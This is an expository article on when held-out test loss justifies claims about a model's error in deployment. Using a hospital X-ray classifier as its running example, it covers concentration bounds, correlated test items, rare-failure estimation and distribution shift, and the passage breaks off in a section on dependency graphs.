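# Held-out loss as a guarantee: what independent sampling proves, and how dependence, selection and distribution shift undo it

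## Held-out loss and the inference drawn from it

A machine-learning model is a function that a computer fits to examples. It takes an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, and returns a prediction. Its builders usually keep some examples out of the fitting, then run the finished model on them and measure how often or how badly it goes wrong. If the error is low, they expect the model to do about as well in use. This inference can be very secure or close to worthless, depending mostly on how the held-out examples were chosen.

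Suppose a hospital has a collection of chest X-rays that doctors have labelled as showing pneumonia or not. Developers fit a classifier to most of them, set the other 1,000 aside, and then find that the classifier mislabels 50 of those 1,000. What can the hospital conclude about how accurate the classifier will be on next month's patients?

A loss is a number that scores one prediction, higher being worse. The simplest loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so that the average loss is just the error rate. (Other losses are graded: a 90% forecast of rain on a dry day can cost more than a 60% forecast.) The held-out loss is the average loss of a finished model on examples that nobody used to build it, and for the X-ray classifier it is 50/1,000, or 0.05. In symbols, with $f$ for the model, $\ell$ for the loss, and $(x_i, y_i)$ for the $i$-th of $n$ held-out inputs with its right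 answer,

$$\hat L(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i).$$

Researchers hold examples out because a model can do perfectly on its training examples and be useless on any others. A lookup table that stores every training X-ray with its label makes no errors on the training set but cannot label the next patient's X-ray. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, trace the use of held-out data back to Bill Highleyman's 1959 thesis on handwritten characters. After years of grand promises from the field, DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department, made the practice a norm in the late 1980s by scoring competing systems on data that their builders had not seen. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls the split into training and test data the "one simple trick" on which machine learning depends. He also lists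 the standard complaints, including that researchers overfit to benchmarks and that results often fail to transfer to the real world.

The hospital has no particular interest in those 1,000 X-rays, since it already has the answers to them. It wants to know about X-rays in general, and for that it needs the expected loss, the average over a whole distribution of cases:

$$L_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P}\,[\ell(f(X), Y)].$$

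Here $P$ is the test distribution, which gives the probability that each possible X-ray, with its right answer, turns up as a test example. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, use the older names, "risk" for the expected loss (many authors write "population risk") and "empirical risk" for the average over a sample. Anyone with the model and the labelled sample can compute the empirical risk, but computing the expected loss requires knowing $P$, which nobody does. So the held-out method infers a model's error rather than measuring it, as Nickel (2024) insists in *No Free Delivery Service*. The 5% calculated from the 50 observed mistakes is an estimate of the expected loss.

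People who report scores often leave it unclear which of the two quantities they mean. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) proposed separate names for them in its *New Report* of February 2026. "Benchmark accuracy" is performance on the fixed set of questions in a test, and "generalized accuracy" is performance over the wider population of similar questions. Estimates of generalized accuracy are more uncertain because they also depend on which questions happened to be chosen for the test. The same answers can therefore show a statistically significant difference between two language models in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

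### Three bodies of data and two relations

The builders fit the model to the training data and score it on the held-out data. The hospital then uses it on the deployment data, the real cases, which come from a distribution $Q$. The hospital wants to know $L_Q(f)$, the expected loss over next month's patients, but it has only the held-out loss $\hat L(f)$.

The held-out loss is likely to be low if the training data resemble the held-out data, because the patterns that helped the model fit the training data also appear in the held-out data. Whether low or high, the loss is informative about performance in deployment if the held-out data resemble the deployment data.

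These relations are separate, though easy to confuse. A classifier that tosses a coin has no training data. If it is scored on a random 1,000 of next month's X-rays, it will make about 500 errors, and that error rate is an excellent estimate of its error rate on the rest. By contrast, a trained classifier might be fit and scored on X-rays from one scanner, then installed in a hospital that uses another. Its held-out loss may be very low and still give almost no information about how well it will do there.

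The usual justification for held-out scores blurs this distinction. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025), a position paper, justifies them on the grounds that the test data come from the same distribution as the training data, so correlations present in training reappear in the test. That is a good reason to expect a low score, but the score can be an accurate estimate without it. Freiesleben and Zezulka note that the model need not have been trained for the problem on which it is evaluated. *Quantitative probing* (2022) makes a fuller assumption, that one distribution produces every example used in fitting and every case the model will later be applied to. This gives both relations at once, which is probably why people so rarely distinguish them.

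The most common way to make a held-out set is to shuffle one dataset and split it. Shuffling makes the training and held-out parts alike by construction, but it does not make either part resemble the cases in deployment. *Beyond Perfect Scores* (2026) cites work by Chekroud and colleagues, who showed in multiple cases that a model trained on one clinical study did not generalize to other, similar studies. Testing on a shuffled held-out part of the first study could not have revealed this failure.

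A bit of bookkeeping keeps the two problems apart:

$$L_Q(f) = \hat L(f) + \big[L_P(f) - \hat L(f)\big] + \big[L_Q(f) - L_P(f)\big].$$

This is true whatever the numbers are. Hardt and Recht write a shorter version with one bracket and call it a tautology. Of the two brackets here, the first is the gap between the loss on the test sample and the loss on the distribution it came from. The second is the gap between the loss on that distribution and the loss on the one in use. A bigger test set normally shrinks the first bracket but doesn't change the second. If the hospital with the wrong scanner tests on a million X-rays instead of a thousand, it only measures the loss on that scanner's images more precisely.

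### Independent, identically distributed, exchangeable

Most theorems about the first bracket assume that the test examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). Repeated draws from a shuffled pack of 52 cards meet both conditions if you put each card back and reshuffle before the next draw. The draws are identically distributed because each has the same 1-in-4 chance of being a heart, and they are independent because no draw affects any other.

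If each card is left out after it is turned up, the cards are still identically distributed, because before anyone looks, the tenth card is as likely to be a heart as the first. But the draws are no longer independent. If the first card is a heart, the chance that the second is a heart drops from 13 in 52 to 12 in 51. The draws still have a weaker property called exchangeability, which means that their order doesn't affect their probability. A heart followed by a spade is exactly as probable as a spade followed by a heart. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) defines an exchangeable sequence as one whose joint distribution stays the same under every reordering, and gives i.i.d. draws and draws without replacement as the two standard cases. Shuffling a finite pile of X-rays and dealing out 1,000 of them is a draw without replacement.

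Draws can also be exchangeable without being independent. If someone tosses a coin to choose between an all-red pack and an all-black pack, then deals from the chosen pack, the colours are exchangeable because reordering cards of the same colour changes nothing. But the first card reveals the colour of all the others. *A tutorial on conformal prediction* (2007) makes the general point that averaging several distributions, each with independent draws, usually produces draws that are exchangeable but dependent. Similarly, a thousand X-rays from one randomly chosen hospital are exchangeable but can be a poor guide to hospitals in general. By de Finetti's theorem, which *Randomness, exchangeability, and conformal prediction* (2025) uses to link exchangeability with the i.i.d. assumption, every exchangeable sequence that could go on forever behaves as if someone picked a distribution at random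 and then made i.i.d. draws from it.

It is easy to draw cards at random because the whole pack is available. Hardt and Recht use polling to show how much harder random sampling can be. To take an i.i.d. sample of eligible US voters, a pollster must repeatedly pick one uniformly at random, each time from all of them, but some people can't be reached and others decline to answer. Populations also change over time, and some are hard even to define. Hardt and Recht give the example of spoken English sentences.

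Machine learning practitioners have mostly stopped trying to sample the way pollsters do. Nickel distinguishes active data collection, in which someone controls the sampling and directs it at the cases of interest, from passive collection, in which someone gathers whatever data a social process has produced. For example, a film-recommendation service wants to know what each user would think of every film, but it only has ratings of films that users came across, often because the service recommended them. A random tenth of those ratings is a good held-out set for predicting similar ratings, but a biased sample of users' opinions about all films.

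Knowing that the test examples are i.i.d. therefore doesn't tell us whether their distribution $P$ matches $Q$, the distribution of cases that the model will meet. "Identically distributed" means that all the test examples come from $P$, and "independent" means that each one provides new evidence about $P$. Whether $P$ matches $Q$ depends on how someone chose the test examples and whether the same process produces the cases in $Q$.

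### Certifying a low loss and explaining it

If the 1,000 X-rays are independent draws from next month's patients, then 50 errors are good evidence that the classifier's error rate on those patients is near 5%. A theorem called Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that the observed error rate differs from the true one by more than a given amount. The argument uses no information about the classifier, so it applies to both a neural network with a billion adjustable numbers and a radiologist's rule of thumb. Nickel regards this as the beauty of the method, because once someone controls how the test data arise, validating a model takes no further assumptions about the world.

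The held-out certificate does not explain why the error rate is low. That question belongs to a separate research programme, generalization theory. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, Zhao (2026) describes it as the study of why high-capacity models, which could fit a great many patterns, perform well beyond their training sample. Answering the question requires examining the model and how its builders trained it. Some answers also yield guarantees without a held-out set, by combining the training loss with a measure of how flexible the class of models is. But Zhao points out that these bounds can be valid yet numerically loose for models that fit their training data perfectly. A loose bound can be part of an explanation and still be too weak to certify anything useful.

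This matters when the cases change. Suppose the classifier's predictions depend mainly on a stamp that the ward with most of the pneumonia happens to put in the corner of its films. The 5% error rate is still correct for that hospital, but it is no use for a hospital without the stamp. The problem could not be detected from the count of 50 errors, though an explanation of the low loss might have revealed it.

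### Four ways for the inference to fail

Freiesleben and Zezulka set out three conditions for reading a held-out score as an expected loss: the test data are independent of the model, they are i.i.d. draws, and there are enough of them. They call these conditions necessary and sufficient. The conditions do seem sufficient, but "necessary" is too strong, because cards dealt without replacement are not independent and still estimate the make-up of the pack at least as well as cards drawn with replacement. The conditions also concern only $P$, and Freiesleben and Zezulka recognise that any wider claim needs further assumptions. An inference from 50 errors in 1,000 test cases to a 5% error rate in use can therefore fail in four ways, since any of the three conditions may not hold or the data in deployment may not follow $P$.

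The test examples may be too few. A classifier with a true error rate of 5% makes no mistakes on ten independent cases about 60% of the time. The examples may also be correlated. If the 1,000 X-rays come from 100 patients, ten each, and the classifier gets either all or none of a patient's X-rays right, the hospital has only 100 independent pieces of evidence. Someone may have selected the examples or the model by looking at results, for instance by keeping only X-rays that an earlier classifier got wrong, or by trying 200 classifiers on the same test set and reporting the best. Or the cases in deployment may differ from the test cases because the patients, the scanner or what doctors count as pneumonia has changed.

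Correlation is perhaps the easiest of these to miss, since a file with 1,000 rows looks like 1,000 independent examples. *Beyond Perfect Scores* says biomedical data commonly fall into "buckets" whose members may well be correlated, and leaves it to a domain expert to judge, before anyone fits a model, whether the data are close enough to i.i.d. An expert seems the right person to ask, because the rows often don't show how they were collected.

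Theorems, experiments and observations of deployed systems all bear on these failures, and are discussed here in that order. A theorem bounds how far the held-out loss is likely to be from the expected loss when certain premises hold, but it doesn't establish whether a given hospital's X-rays satisfy them. Experimenters can break one premise on purpose, say by collecting a second test set from scratch, and measure the effect, but only for the models and datasets they picked. Observations of deployed systems cover the cases people care about, but they mix several failures together and often lack right answers to score against. For example, a hospital that acts on its classifier's predictions may never find out which of the patients it sent home had pneumonia.

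## Theorems for independent draws from one distribution

Suppose that the hospital's 1,000 X-rays are independent draws from the test distribution $P$. The 50 errors then put an upper limit on the classifier's expected loss, and the usual way to calculate it is with Hoeffding's inequality, which the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963. It is a concentration bound, a theorem that limits the probability that an average lies far from its expectation. Take a loss between 0 and 1, a model $f$ that its builders finished before anyone drew the test examples, and any margin $\varepsilon > 0$. Then

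$$\Pr\big[L_P(f) - \hat L(f) \ge \varepsilon\big] \le e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

The probability here is over the draw of the $n$ test examples. To get a limit out of the inequality, the hospital picks a risk $\delta$ of being wrong, sets the right-hand side equal to $\delta$ and solves for $\varepsilon$. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$L_P(f) < \hat L(f) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

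At 95% confidence, $\delta$ is 0.05, and with $n = 1{,}000$ the square root is 0.039. So the hospital can conclude that the error rate is below about 8.9%, the observed 5% plus a margin of 3.9 points. For limits on both sides, $2/\delta$ replaces $1/\delta$ and the margin grows to 4.3 points. The 95% describes how reliable the procedure is over repeated use. If many hospitals each tested a classifier this way, no more than about one in twenty would get a limit below its classifier's true error rate.

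### What each assumption does in the proof

Let $Z_i$ be the loss on the $i$-th test example, $\bar Z$ the average of the $Z_i$ (the held-out loss), and $\mu$ the expected loss $L_P(f)$.

Since every example comes from $P$, each $Z_i$ has expectation $\mu$, and so does their average. The average is therefore an unbiased estimate of $\mu$. *Some uses of the binomial distribution* (Hsu, 2023) derives this property for the test error rate. Unbiasedness doesn't require independence. A thousand copies of one randomly drawn X-ray would also give an unbiased estimate, but a useless one, because the measured error rate would always be 0% or 100%.

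With independent examples, errors above and below the expectation tend to cancel. The sum of $n$ independent deviations typically grows only like $\sqrt n$, so their average shrinks roughly like $1/\sqrt n$. For a true error rate $\theta$, the standard deviation of the test error rate is $\sqrt{\theta(1-\theta)/n}$, or 0.7 percentage points for a 5% error rate and 1,000 X-rays. Halving the margin therefore takes four times as many examples, and a Hoeffding margin of one percentage point takes about 15,000 X-rays.

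To turn the cancellation into a bound, Hoeffding's argument starts from Markov's inequality: a quantity that is never negative and averages 1 can reach 20 at most a twentieth of the time. The proof applies this to an exponential, which becomes very large when the held-out loss is far too low. For any $\lambda > 0$,

$$\Pr[\mu - \bar Z \ge \varepsilon] = \Pr\Big[e^{\lambda\sum_i(\mu - Z_i)} \ge e^{\lambda n\varepsilon}\Big] \le e^{-\lambda n\varepsilon}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[e^{\lambda\sum_i(\mu - Z_i)}\Big].$$

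The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, so if the $Z_i$ are independent, its expectation is the product of the individual expectations, $\prod_i \mathbb{E}[e^{\lambda(\mu - Z_i)}]$. The proof uses independence only here. Hoeffding showed that when the loss $Z_i$ lies between 0 and 1, each factor is at most $e^{\lambda^2/8}$. The whole bound is then $e^{-\lambda n\varepsilon + n\lambda^2/8}$, which is smallest at $\lambda = 4\varepsilon$, where it equals $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$.

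None of these steps requires the $Z_i$ to share a distribution. Suppose 500 of the X-rays come from a scanner on which the classifier errs 2% of the time and 500 from another on which it errs 8% of the time. The held-out loss still concentrates, around 5%, but a hospital that owns only the second scanner will see 8%. So "identically distributed" settles what the held-out loss is an estimate of, and independence settles how close the estimate is likely to be. (Related bounds for martingales, a kind of dependent sequence, get by with less than independence.)

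The proof also treats $Z_i$ as a function of the $i$-th example alone. *Testing for Overfitting* (Schmidt, 2025) explains that this is true only for a finished model. If the builders fit the classifier to the same 1,000 X-rays, the loss on the first X-ray also depends on the other 999, because changing any of them could have produced a different classifier. The lookup table is the extreme case of this dependence. Schmidt points out that adjusting a model's settings to lower the held-out loss has the same effect as training on the held-out data. *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (Langford, 2005) describes the proper order as a game in which a learner must commit to a classifier before a verifier shows any test examples. Builders who want to compare many candidates on one test set need different bounds with wider margins.

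### The exact bound for error rates

Hoeffding's inequality covers every loss between 0 and 1, and this generality makes it loose for error rates. When each loss is either 0 or 1, the number of errors in $n$ independent tests follows the binomial distribution, like the number of heads in $n$ tosses of a biased coin. The hospital can therefore work out the limit directly. Langford's "test set bound" is the largest error rate at which the classifier would still have at least a probability $\delta$ of making $k$ errors or fewer:

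$$\max\Big\{p : \sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}p^j(1-p)^{n-j} \ge \delta\Big\}.$$

With 50 errors in 1,000 and $\delta = 0.05$, this comes to about 6.3%. If the true error rate were 6.3%, only one test set in twenty would contain 50 errors or fewer, and a higher true rate would make that result rarer.

Why is 8.9% so much worse? Most of the gap comes from the variance. The factor $e^{\lambda^2/8}$ has to be large enough for every possible loss between 0 and 1, including the most variable one, a classifier that is wrong half the time. That classifier's test error rate has a standard deviation of 1.6 points over 1,000 tests, more than twice the 0.7 points of a classifier with a 5% error rate. Langford proves a sharper version, the Chernoff bound, by the same route through Markov's inequality and independence, but he calculates each factor exactly for the error rate in question. With $q$ for the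 observed error rate and $p$ for the true one, his version rules out any $p$ above $q$ for which

$$q\ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p} > \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

For the X-rays this gives 6.9%. The remaining 0.6 points are the cost of Markov's inequality, a crude step that the binomial calculation avoids.

The difference between Hoeffding's method and the exact one matters most for accurate classifiers. Langford gives an example with 38 errors in 100 tests, where the two-sided limits at 90% confidence are 26% and 50% by Hoeffding's method and 30% and 47% by the exact one. His lecture slides *Practical Generalization Bounds* (2005) include an example with 2 errors in 100, where the upper limit is 14.2% by Hoeffding's method and 6.2% by the exact one. Hoeffding's lower limit in that example is about minus 10%, which is valid but uninformative because an error rate can't be negative.

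Many people use neither method and instead report the observed error rate plus or minus two standard deviations estimated from the sample. This works tolerably for 50 errors in 1,000 examples, but Langford objects that it can fail badly when the error rate is near zero. If a classifier makes no errors on its test set, the estimated standard deviation is zero, so the interval has zero width and implies that the classifier is perfect, even if it was tested on only ten examples.

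The exact binomial calculation doesn't work for graded losses, because nobody knows the shape of their distribution. The only option for these losses is to sharpen the inequality itself, which proved hard. According to *On Hoeffding's inequalities* (Bentkus, 2004), nobody improved on Hoeffding's results until 1995, when Michel Talagrand added missing factors to two of the theorems.

### Losses without a ceiling

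Some losses have no maximum. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and its log loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. The loss is 0.7 for a probability of one half and 13.8 for a probability of one in a million, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

When losses can be very large, a test set can miss the cases that determine the average. A model might have a loss of 1 on every text except one in 100,000, where its loss is some huge number $M$. A sample of 1,000 independent texts has a 99% chance of containing none of the exceptions, in which case the held-out loss is exactly 1. The expected loss is about $1 + M/100{,}000$. That might be 1.001 or 1,000, and no formula that uses only such a sample could distinguish the two.

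One remedy is to cap the loss at some number $B$. Hoeffding's inequality then holds with a margin $B$ times as wide, but it limits only the expected capped loss. The builders can also put the cap into the model by mixing a little of the uniform distribution into its predictions. If they spread 1% of the probability evenly over a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, every token gets a probability of at least one in ten million, and the log loss cannot exceed 16.1. The mixing raises the loss on any token by at most 0.01, which seems acceptable. The margin is still wide, at about 0.62 for 1,000 independently drawn tokens.

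Alternatively, the evaluator can assume a bound on one of the loss's moments, such as its variance. If the standard deviation is at most $\sigma$, Chebyshev's inequality puts the average within $\sigma/\sqrt{n\delta}$ of its expectation with probability at least $1-\delta$. For the hospital's numbers, this margin is $0.14\,\sigma$. The sample can't confirm the assumption about $\sigma$, because it probably missed any texts that would make the variance enormous.

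### Random samples from a fixed pool

So far, the randomness has come from patients arriving independently, but an evaluator can supply it instead. *Week 3* (Wang, 2026), from a course on learning theory at the University of California, San Diego, starts from a fixed pool of cases and makes no assumption about where they came from. A finished classifier gets each X-ray in the pool either right or wrong, so for testing, the pool is a list of $N$ zeros and ones. The evaluator picks $n$ of them at random, without replacement, and averages them.

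Hoeffding's inequality also holds for this average, with the same factor $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$ whatever the size of the pool. Because the draws are made without replacement, each error drawn makes the next a little less likely, so the sample average deviates no further than it would with independent draws. In the proof, the equation that relied on independence becomes an inequality in the direction the bound needs.

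The hospital probably cares about the X-rays that nobody has checked. Since the sample and the rest make up the whole pool, simple algebra gives

$$L_{\text{rest}} - \hat L = \frac{N}{N-n}\,\big(L_{\text{pool}} - \hat L\big).$$

Suppose the hospital has an archive of 10,000 unlabelled X-rays. Doctors label a random 1,000 of them, and the classifier is wrong on 50. With 95% confidence, the error rate is below 8.9% on the whole archive and below 9.3% on the other 9,000. The result would hold even if the archive contained ten near-identical images of every patient, or if someone had maliciously filled it with hard cases. It does require the builders to finish the classifier before the evaluator draws the sample. The factor $N/(N-n)$ also becomes very large when almost all the images have been labelled. As Wang notes, an average over many cases need not match the loss on a single remaining one.

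### An assumption that nobody can check

Raginsky and Recht (2026), in *Separating Geometry from Probability in the Analysis of Generalization*, argue that nobody can verify i.i.d. assumptions even in principle. A reader can check how many X-rays a test set contains and how many the classifier got wrong. But the distribution $P$ is a theoretical construct, and no inspection of 1,000 files could establish that they are independent draws from it. Evidence can count against the assumption, for example if errors cluster in one week of the year, but it can't confirm it. Langford (2005) relies on the assumption throughout but concedes that independent sampling is the "only unverifiable assumption" in his model. His example was rain forecasting, where he thought independence a reasonable approximation for well-separated days.

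Raginsky and Recht propose to do as much as possible without probability. For a model $f$, a sample $S_{\text{in}}$ already in hand and a later sample $S_{\text{out}}$, they look for bounds of the form

$$L(S_{\text{out}}, f) \le L(S_{\text{in}}, f) + \text{dissim}(S_{\text{out}}, S_{\text{in}}),$$

where the last term measures how unlike the two samples are. One of their theorems concerns a procedure that fits the first sample perfectly and, among all the functions that do so, picks the one with the smallest norm (roughly, the simplest). In the usual mathematical setting for such problems, its average squared error on the second sample is at most

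$$D^2\,\big(\|\hat f_{\text{both}}\|^2 - \|\hat f_{\text{in}}\|^2\big).$$

Here $D$ measures how much a function of norm 1 can vary on the new inputs while being zero on the old ones. The bracket is the extra complexity needed to fit both samples rather than just the first. So the error is small if the new inputs lie close to the old ones, or if a function that fits both samples is hardly more complex than the one fitted to the first. This holds however the two samples were produced.

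Another of their theorems is about support vector machines, classifiers that separate two classes with the widest possible gap. Suppose we remove one example from the data, refit the machine, and measure its loss on the removed example. Averaged over all $n$ examples, this loss is at most $R^2\|f\|^2/n$, where $R$ is the size of the largest input and $\|f\|$ grows as the gap narrows. This bound also involves no probability. If we then assume the data are i.i.d., it becomes a bound on the probability of an error on a new case, and Raginsky and Recht show that it matches the best that any method can guarantee. The i.i.d. assumption is needed only for this last step, to ensure that future data resemble the present data on average.

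The deterministic version still needs an assumption about the future, as Raginsky and Recht acknowledge. The bound for the smallest-norm procedure contains $\hat f_{\text{both}}$, which depends on the right answers for the second sample, so the hospital can't calculate it for next month's patients. It would have to assume that the term will be small, which is hardly easier to verify than independence. The deterministic version mostly makes clearer what the hospital is assuming. Raginsky and Recht also list some established probabilistic arguments that don't translate into deterministic ones.

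Random sampling answers the objection, but only for the pool that was sampled. An auditor can read the code to check that a random number generator chose the sample from a list of 10,000 files. Next month's patients are not on that list, so the hospital still has to assume that they will resemble the patients who are. It could instead store next month's X-rays as they come in and then have doctors label a random sample of them. This would give a guarantee about real use with no assumption about patients or scanners, but the guarantee would come after the classifier had already been used on those X-rays.

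### Subgroups and rare failures

A limit on the average error rate does not show how the errors are distributed among patients. Suppose 40 of the hospital's 1,000 X-rays are of children, and the classifier gets 20 of those wrong and 30 of the other 960. The overall error rate is 5% and the exact limit is still 6.3%, but the classifier is no better than a coin toss for children. The hospital could calculate a separate limit for them, but with only 40 cases Hoeffding's margin is 19 points. It would need to collect more children's X-rays to get a useful guarantee for them.

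Rare failures are a harder problem, because the sample may contain none. If a system fails with probability $p$ on each use, it passes $n$ independent tests without a failure with probability $(1-p)^n$, which is at most $e^{-pn}$. Setting this equal to $\delta$ gives Langford's bound for a perfect score,

$$p \le \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n},$$

or roughly $3/n$ at 95% confidence. This is far better than Hoeffding's inequality, which for 3,000 clean tests gives a limit of 2.2% where this one gives 0.1%. Even so, a failure rate of 0.1% means 1,000 failures in a million uses. To get the limit down to one in a million, the evaluator would need three million tests without a failure.

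Even rare harmful answers matter at the scale at which companies run language models. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, point out that a model with a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer still gives about one a day if it receives a million queries a day. They also show that testing each query only once reveals little. When they gave Llama-3.1-8B 313 harmful requests once each, it produced a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests drew at least one harmful answer.

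Angell and colleagues estimate such small probabilities by importance sampling. They sample answers from an altered copy of the model that gives harmful answers more often, then weight each harmful answer by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the copy. The estimate is unbiased if the copy can produce every answer the original can. For probabilities of around one in 10,000, 500 samples were enough, which is 10 to 20 times fewer than direct counting needs. This is one of the few settings where the draws are clearly independent, because the evaluator generates each answer with fresh random numbers. The samples could still miss a harmful answer that the copy rarely gives. The check on the estimates was a direct count over 10,000 answers, so it provides little evidence about probabilities far below one in 10,000.

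These estimates are for one request at a time, and Angell and colleagues found that harmless rewording could change the probability by several orders of magnitude. The worst request among millions is therefore likely to be untested. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict how likely that request is to produce the unwanted behaviour. For each test query, they estimate $p$, the probability that the model's answer shows the behaviour, and convert it to a score, $-\ln(-\ln p)$. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that the highest score expected among $n$ queries rises linearly with $\ln n$. So they fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it to the number of queries expected in deployment.

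In tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, the method used 900 queries to forecast the worst among 90,000, and 86% of its forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of sample sizes, the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

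Neither result contradicts the $3/n$ limit, which applies to someone who knows only that $n$ tests passed. Jones and colleagues use a probability for each query, which gives more information than a pass or fail. They also assume that the straight line continues beyond the data, which no theorem guarantees for a particular model, and that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. They acknowledge that ten points are a fragile basis for a line.

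### Why the loss is low

The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert developed in the 1990s, show how much is missing from a bound that does not account for how the model works. Averaged over every possible way of assigning right answers to inputs, with each way counted equally, every learning algorithm has the same expected error on inputs outside the training set. For example, if two X-rays are missing from the training set and each may or may not show pneumonia, there are four possible pairs of answers. Whatever a classifier predicts, it makes no errors for one pair, one error for two pairs and two errors for the last, so it is wrong half the time on average.

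Roos, Grünwald and colleagues (2006), in *Generalization to Unseen Cases*, accept the theorems but find it too pessimistic to conclude, as some people have, that observed error means nothing for unseen cases without prior assumptions. The theorems are about error on inputs that were not in the training set, whereas the expected loss covers all inputs. Roos and colleagues show that the two differ by at most the probability that a new case repeats a training input. If repeats were common, the training set would contain many, so a training set with few repeats is evidence that the difference is small. Any ordinary bound on the expected loss then also applies to unseen cases, once this small difference is added. For a dataset of 4,177 abalone (a shellfish) with no repeats, the difference is at most 4 percentage points at 95% confidence. For 20,000 images of letters with 1,332 repeats, the limit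 is 65 percentage points, which is too large to be useful.

A 6.3% limit on the error rate still seems odd when the average over all possible worlds is 50%. In nearly all of those worlds, the hospital's classifier would have been wrong on about half of the 1,000 test X-rays. By Hoeffding's inequality, a classifier with a true error rate of 50% makes 50 errors or fewer with a probability below 1 in $10^{175}$. A person who was certain that all assignments of answers were equally likely would have to attribute the result to chance and still expect 50% errors on the next batch. Anyone with the slightest doubt about that would instead conclude that the answers follow some pattern and that the classifier's training suited it. The bound does not identify the pattern, and the limit would be the same 6.3% for a classifier that relied on the ward's stamp.

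## Theorems for test examples that depend on one another

Reading tests for language models usually ask several questions about each passage. A model that misunderstands a passage is likely to get several questions about it wrong, so 1,000 answers about 50 passages provide less information than 1,000 answers about 1,000 passages. Hoeffding's proof also doesn't apply to such answers, because it uses independence to turn the expectation of a product into a product of expectations. Other theorems allow dependence, but most of them have much wider margins, and the one that keeps Hoeffding's margin bounds a different quantity.

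### A floor under the variance

Suppose that every loss has variance $\sigma^2$ and that every pair of losses has the same correlation $\rho$, which is 0 for unrelated losses and 1 for losses that always match. The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus the covariances of all the pairs. With $n$ losses, there are $n$ variances of $\sigma^2$ and $n(n-1)$ covariances of $\rho\sigma^2$ (counting each pair in both orders). Dividing by $n^2$ gives the variance of the average:

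$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar Z) = \frac{n\sigma^2 + n(n-1)\rho\sigma^2}{n^2} = \rho\sigma^2 + \frac{(1-\rho)\sigma^2}{n}.$$

More examples shrink the second term, but the first stays at $\rho\sigma^2$ however large the test is. The effective sample size is the number of independent examples whose average would have the same variance. For a positive $\rho$, it cannot exceed $1/\rho$. If every pair of X-rays in a test has a correlation of 0.01, which is too small to notice, a million of them have an effective sample size just under 100.

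### Clusters and the design effect

Questions about different passages may well be unrelated. Suppose an evaluator draws the passages independently and asks $m$ questions about each, with correlation $\rho$ between the losses on the same passage. Each loss is now correlated with only $m-1$ others, so

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar Z) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\big[1 + (m-1)\rho\big].$$

The factor in brackets is the design effect, which *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) credits to the survey statistician Leslie Kish. Dividing the number of questions by it gives the effective sample size. For 1,000 questions, with 20 on each of 50 passages and $\rho = 0.3$, the design effect is $1 + 19 \times 0.3 = 6.7$, so the effective sample size is about 149. If the model's error rate is 5%, the standard deviation of the held-out loss is 1.8 percentage points, compared with 0.7 if the questions were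 independent.

Writing more questions about the same passages hardly helps. Doubling the number of questions would raise the effective sample size from 149 to 157, and however many we wrote, it could not exceed $50/0.3$, or about 167. Doubling the number of passages would double the effective sample size.

Real passages have different numbers of questions, and some pairs of questions are more closely related than others. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends a clustered standard error, which evaluators can calculate from the scores without assuming a single value of $\rho$. For every pair of questions in the same cluster, they multiply the two scores' deviations from the overall average, then add these products to the usual estimate of the variance. Miller calls the result a "sliding scale" between treating each cluster as one observation and treating every question as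 independent. On real benchmarks, he found clustered standard errors up to three times as large as the naive ones. Didenko and colleagues warn that clustered estimates tend to be too small when there are few clusters. They give about 50 as the usual minimum, which the test with 50 passages barely meets.

A standard error is an estimate, though, and a guarantee costs more. The 50 passage averages are independent and lie between 0 and 1, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to them directly. At 95% confidence, the one-sided margin is

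$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln 20}{2 \times 50}} \approx 0.173,$$

or about 17 points instead of the 3.9 for 1,000 independent questions. Putting the effective sample size of 149 into the same formula would have suggested 10 points.

The guarantee is wider because it doesn't use the value of $\rho$, so it must also cover a model that gets either all or none of the questions about each passage right. For that model $\rho$ is 1, and 50 passages provide only as much information as 50 independent questions. When $\rho$ is 0.3, a passage average has only a third of the variance of a single loss, but Hoeffding's inequality doesn't use the smaller variance. The evaluator can't simply plug in 0.3 either, because it is estimated from the same 50 passages. If the evaluator knew the variance, Bernstein's inequality, which uses it, would reduce the margin to about 7 points for a model with a 5% error rate.

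### Dependency graphs

Groups of dependent examples can overlap. For instance, an X-ray may share a patient with some X-rays and a radiographer with others. A dependency graph represents each example as a point and links examples that may be dependent. *Generalization bounds for learning under graph-dependence* (Zhang and Amini, 2022) defines the graph so that any two groups of examples with no link between them must be independent.

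In 2004, Svante Janson extended Hoeffding's inequality to such graphs. Colour the examples so that no two linked examples have the same colour. All examples of one colour are then independent, so Hoeffding's argument works for each colour separately. The colours still depend on one another, but Janson combined them using the convexity of the exponential function, which doesn't require independence. In the form that *Hölder-type inequalities and their applications to concentration and correlation bounds* (2015) gives for losses between 0 and 1, the result amounts to
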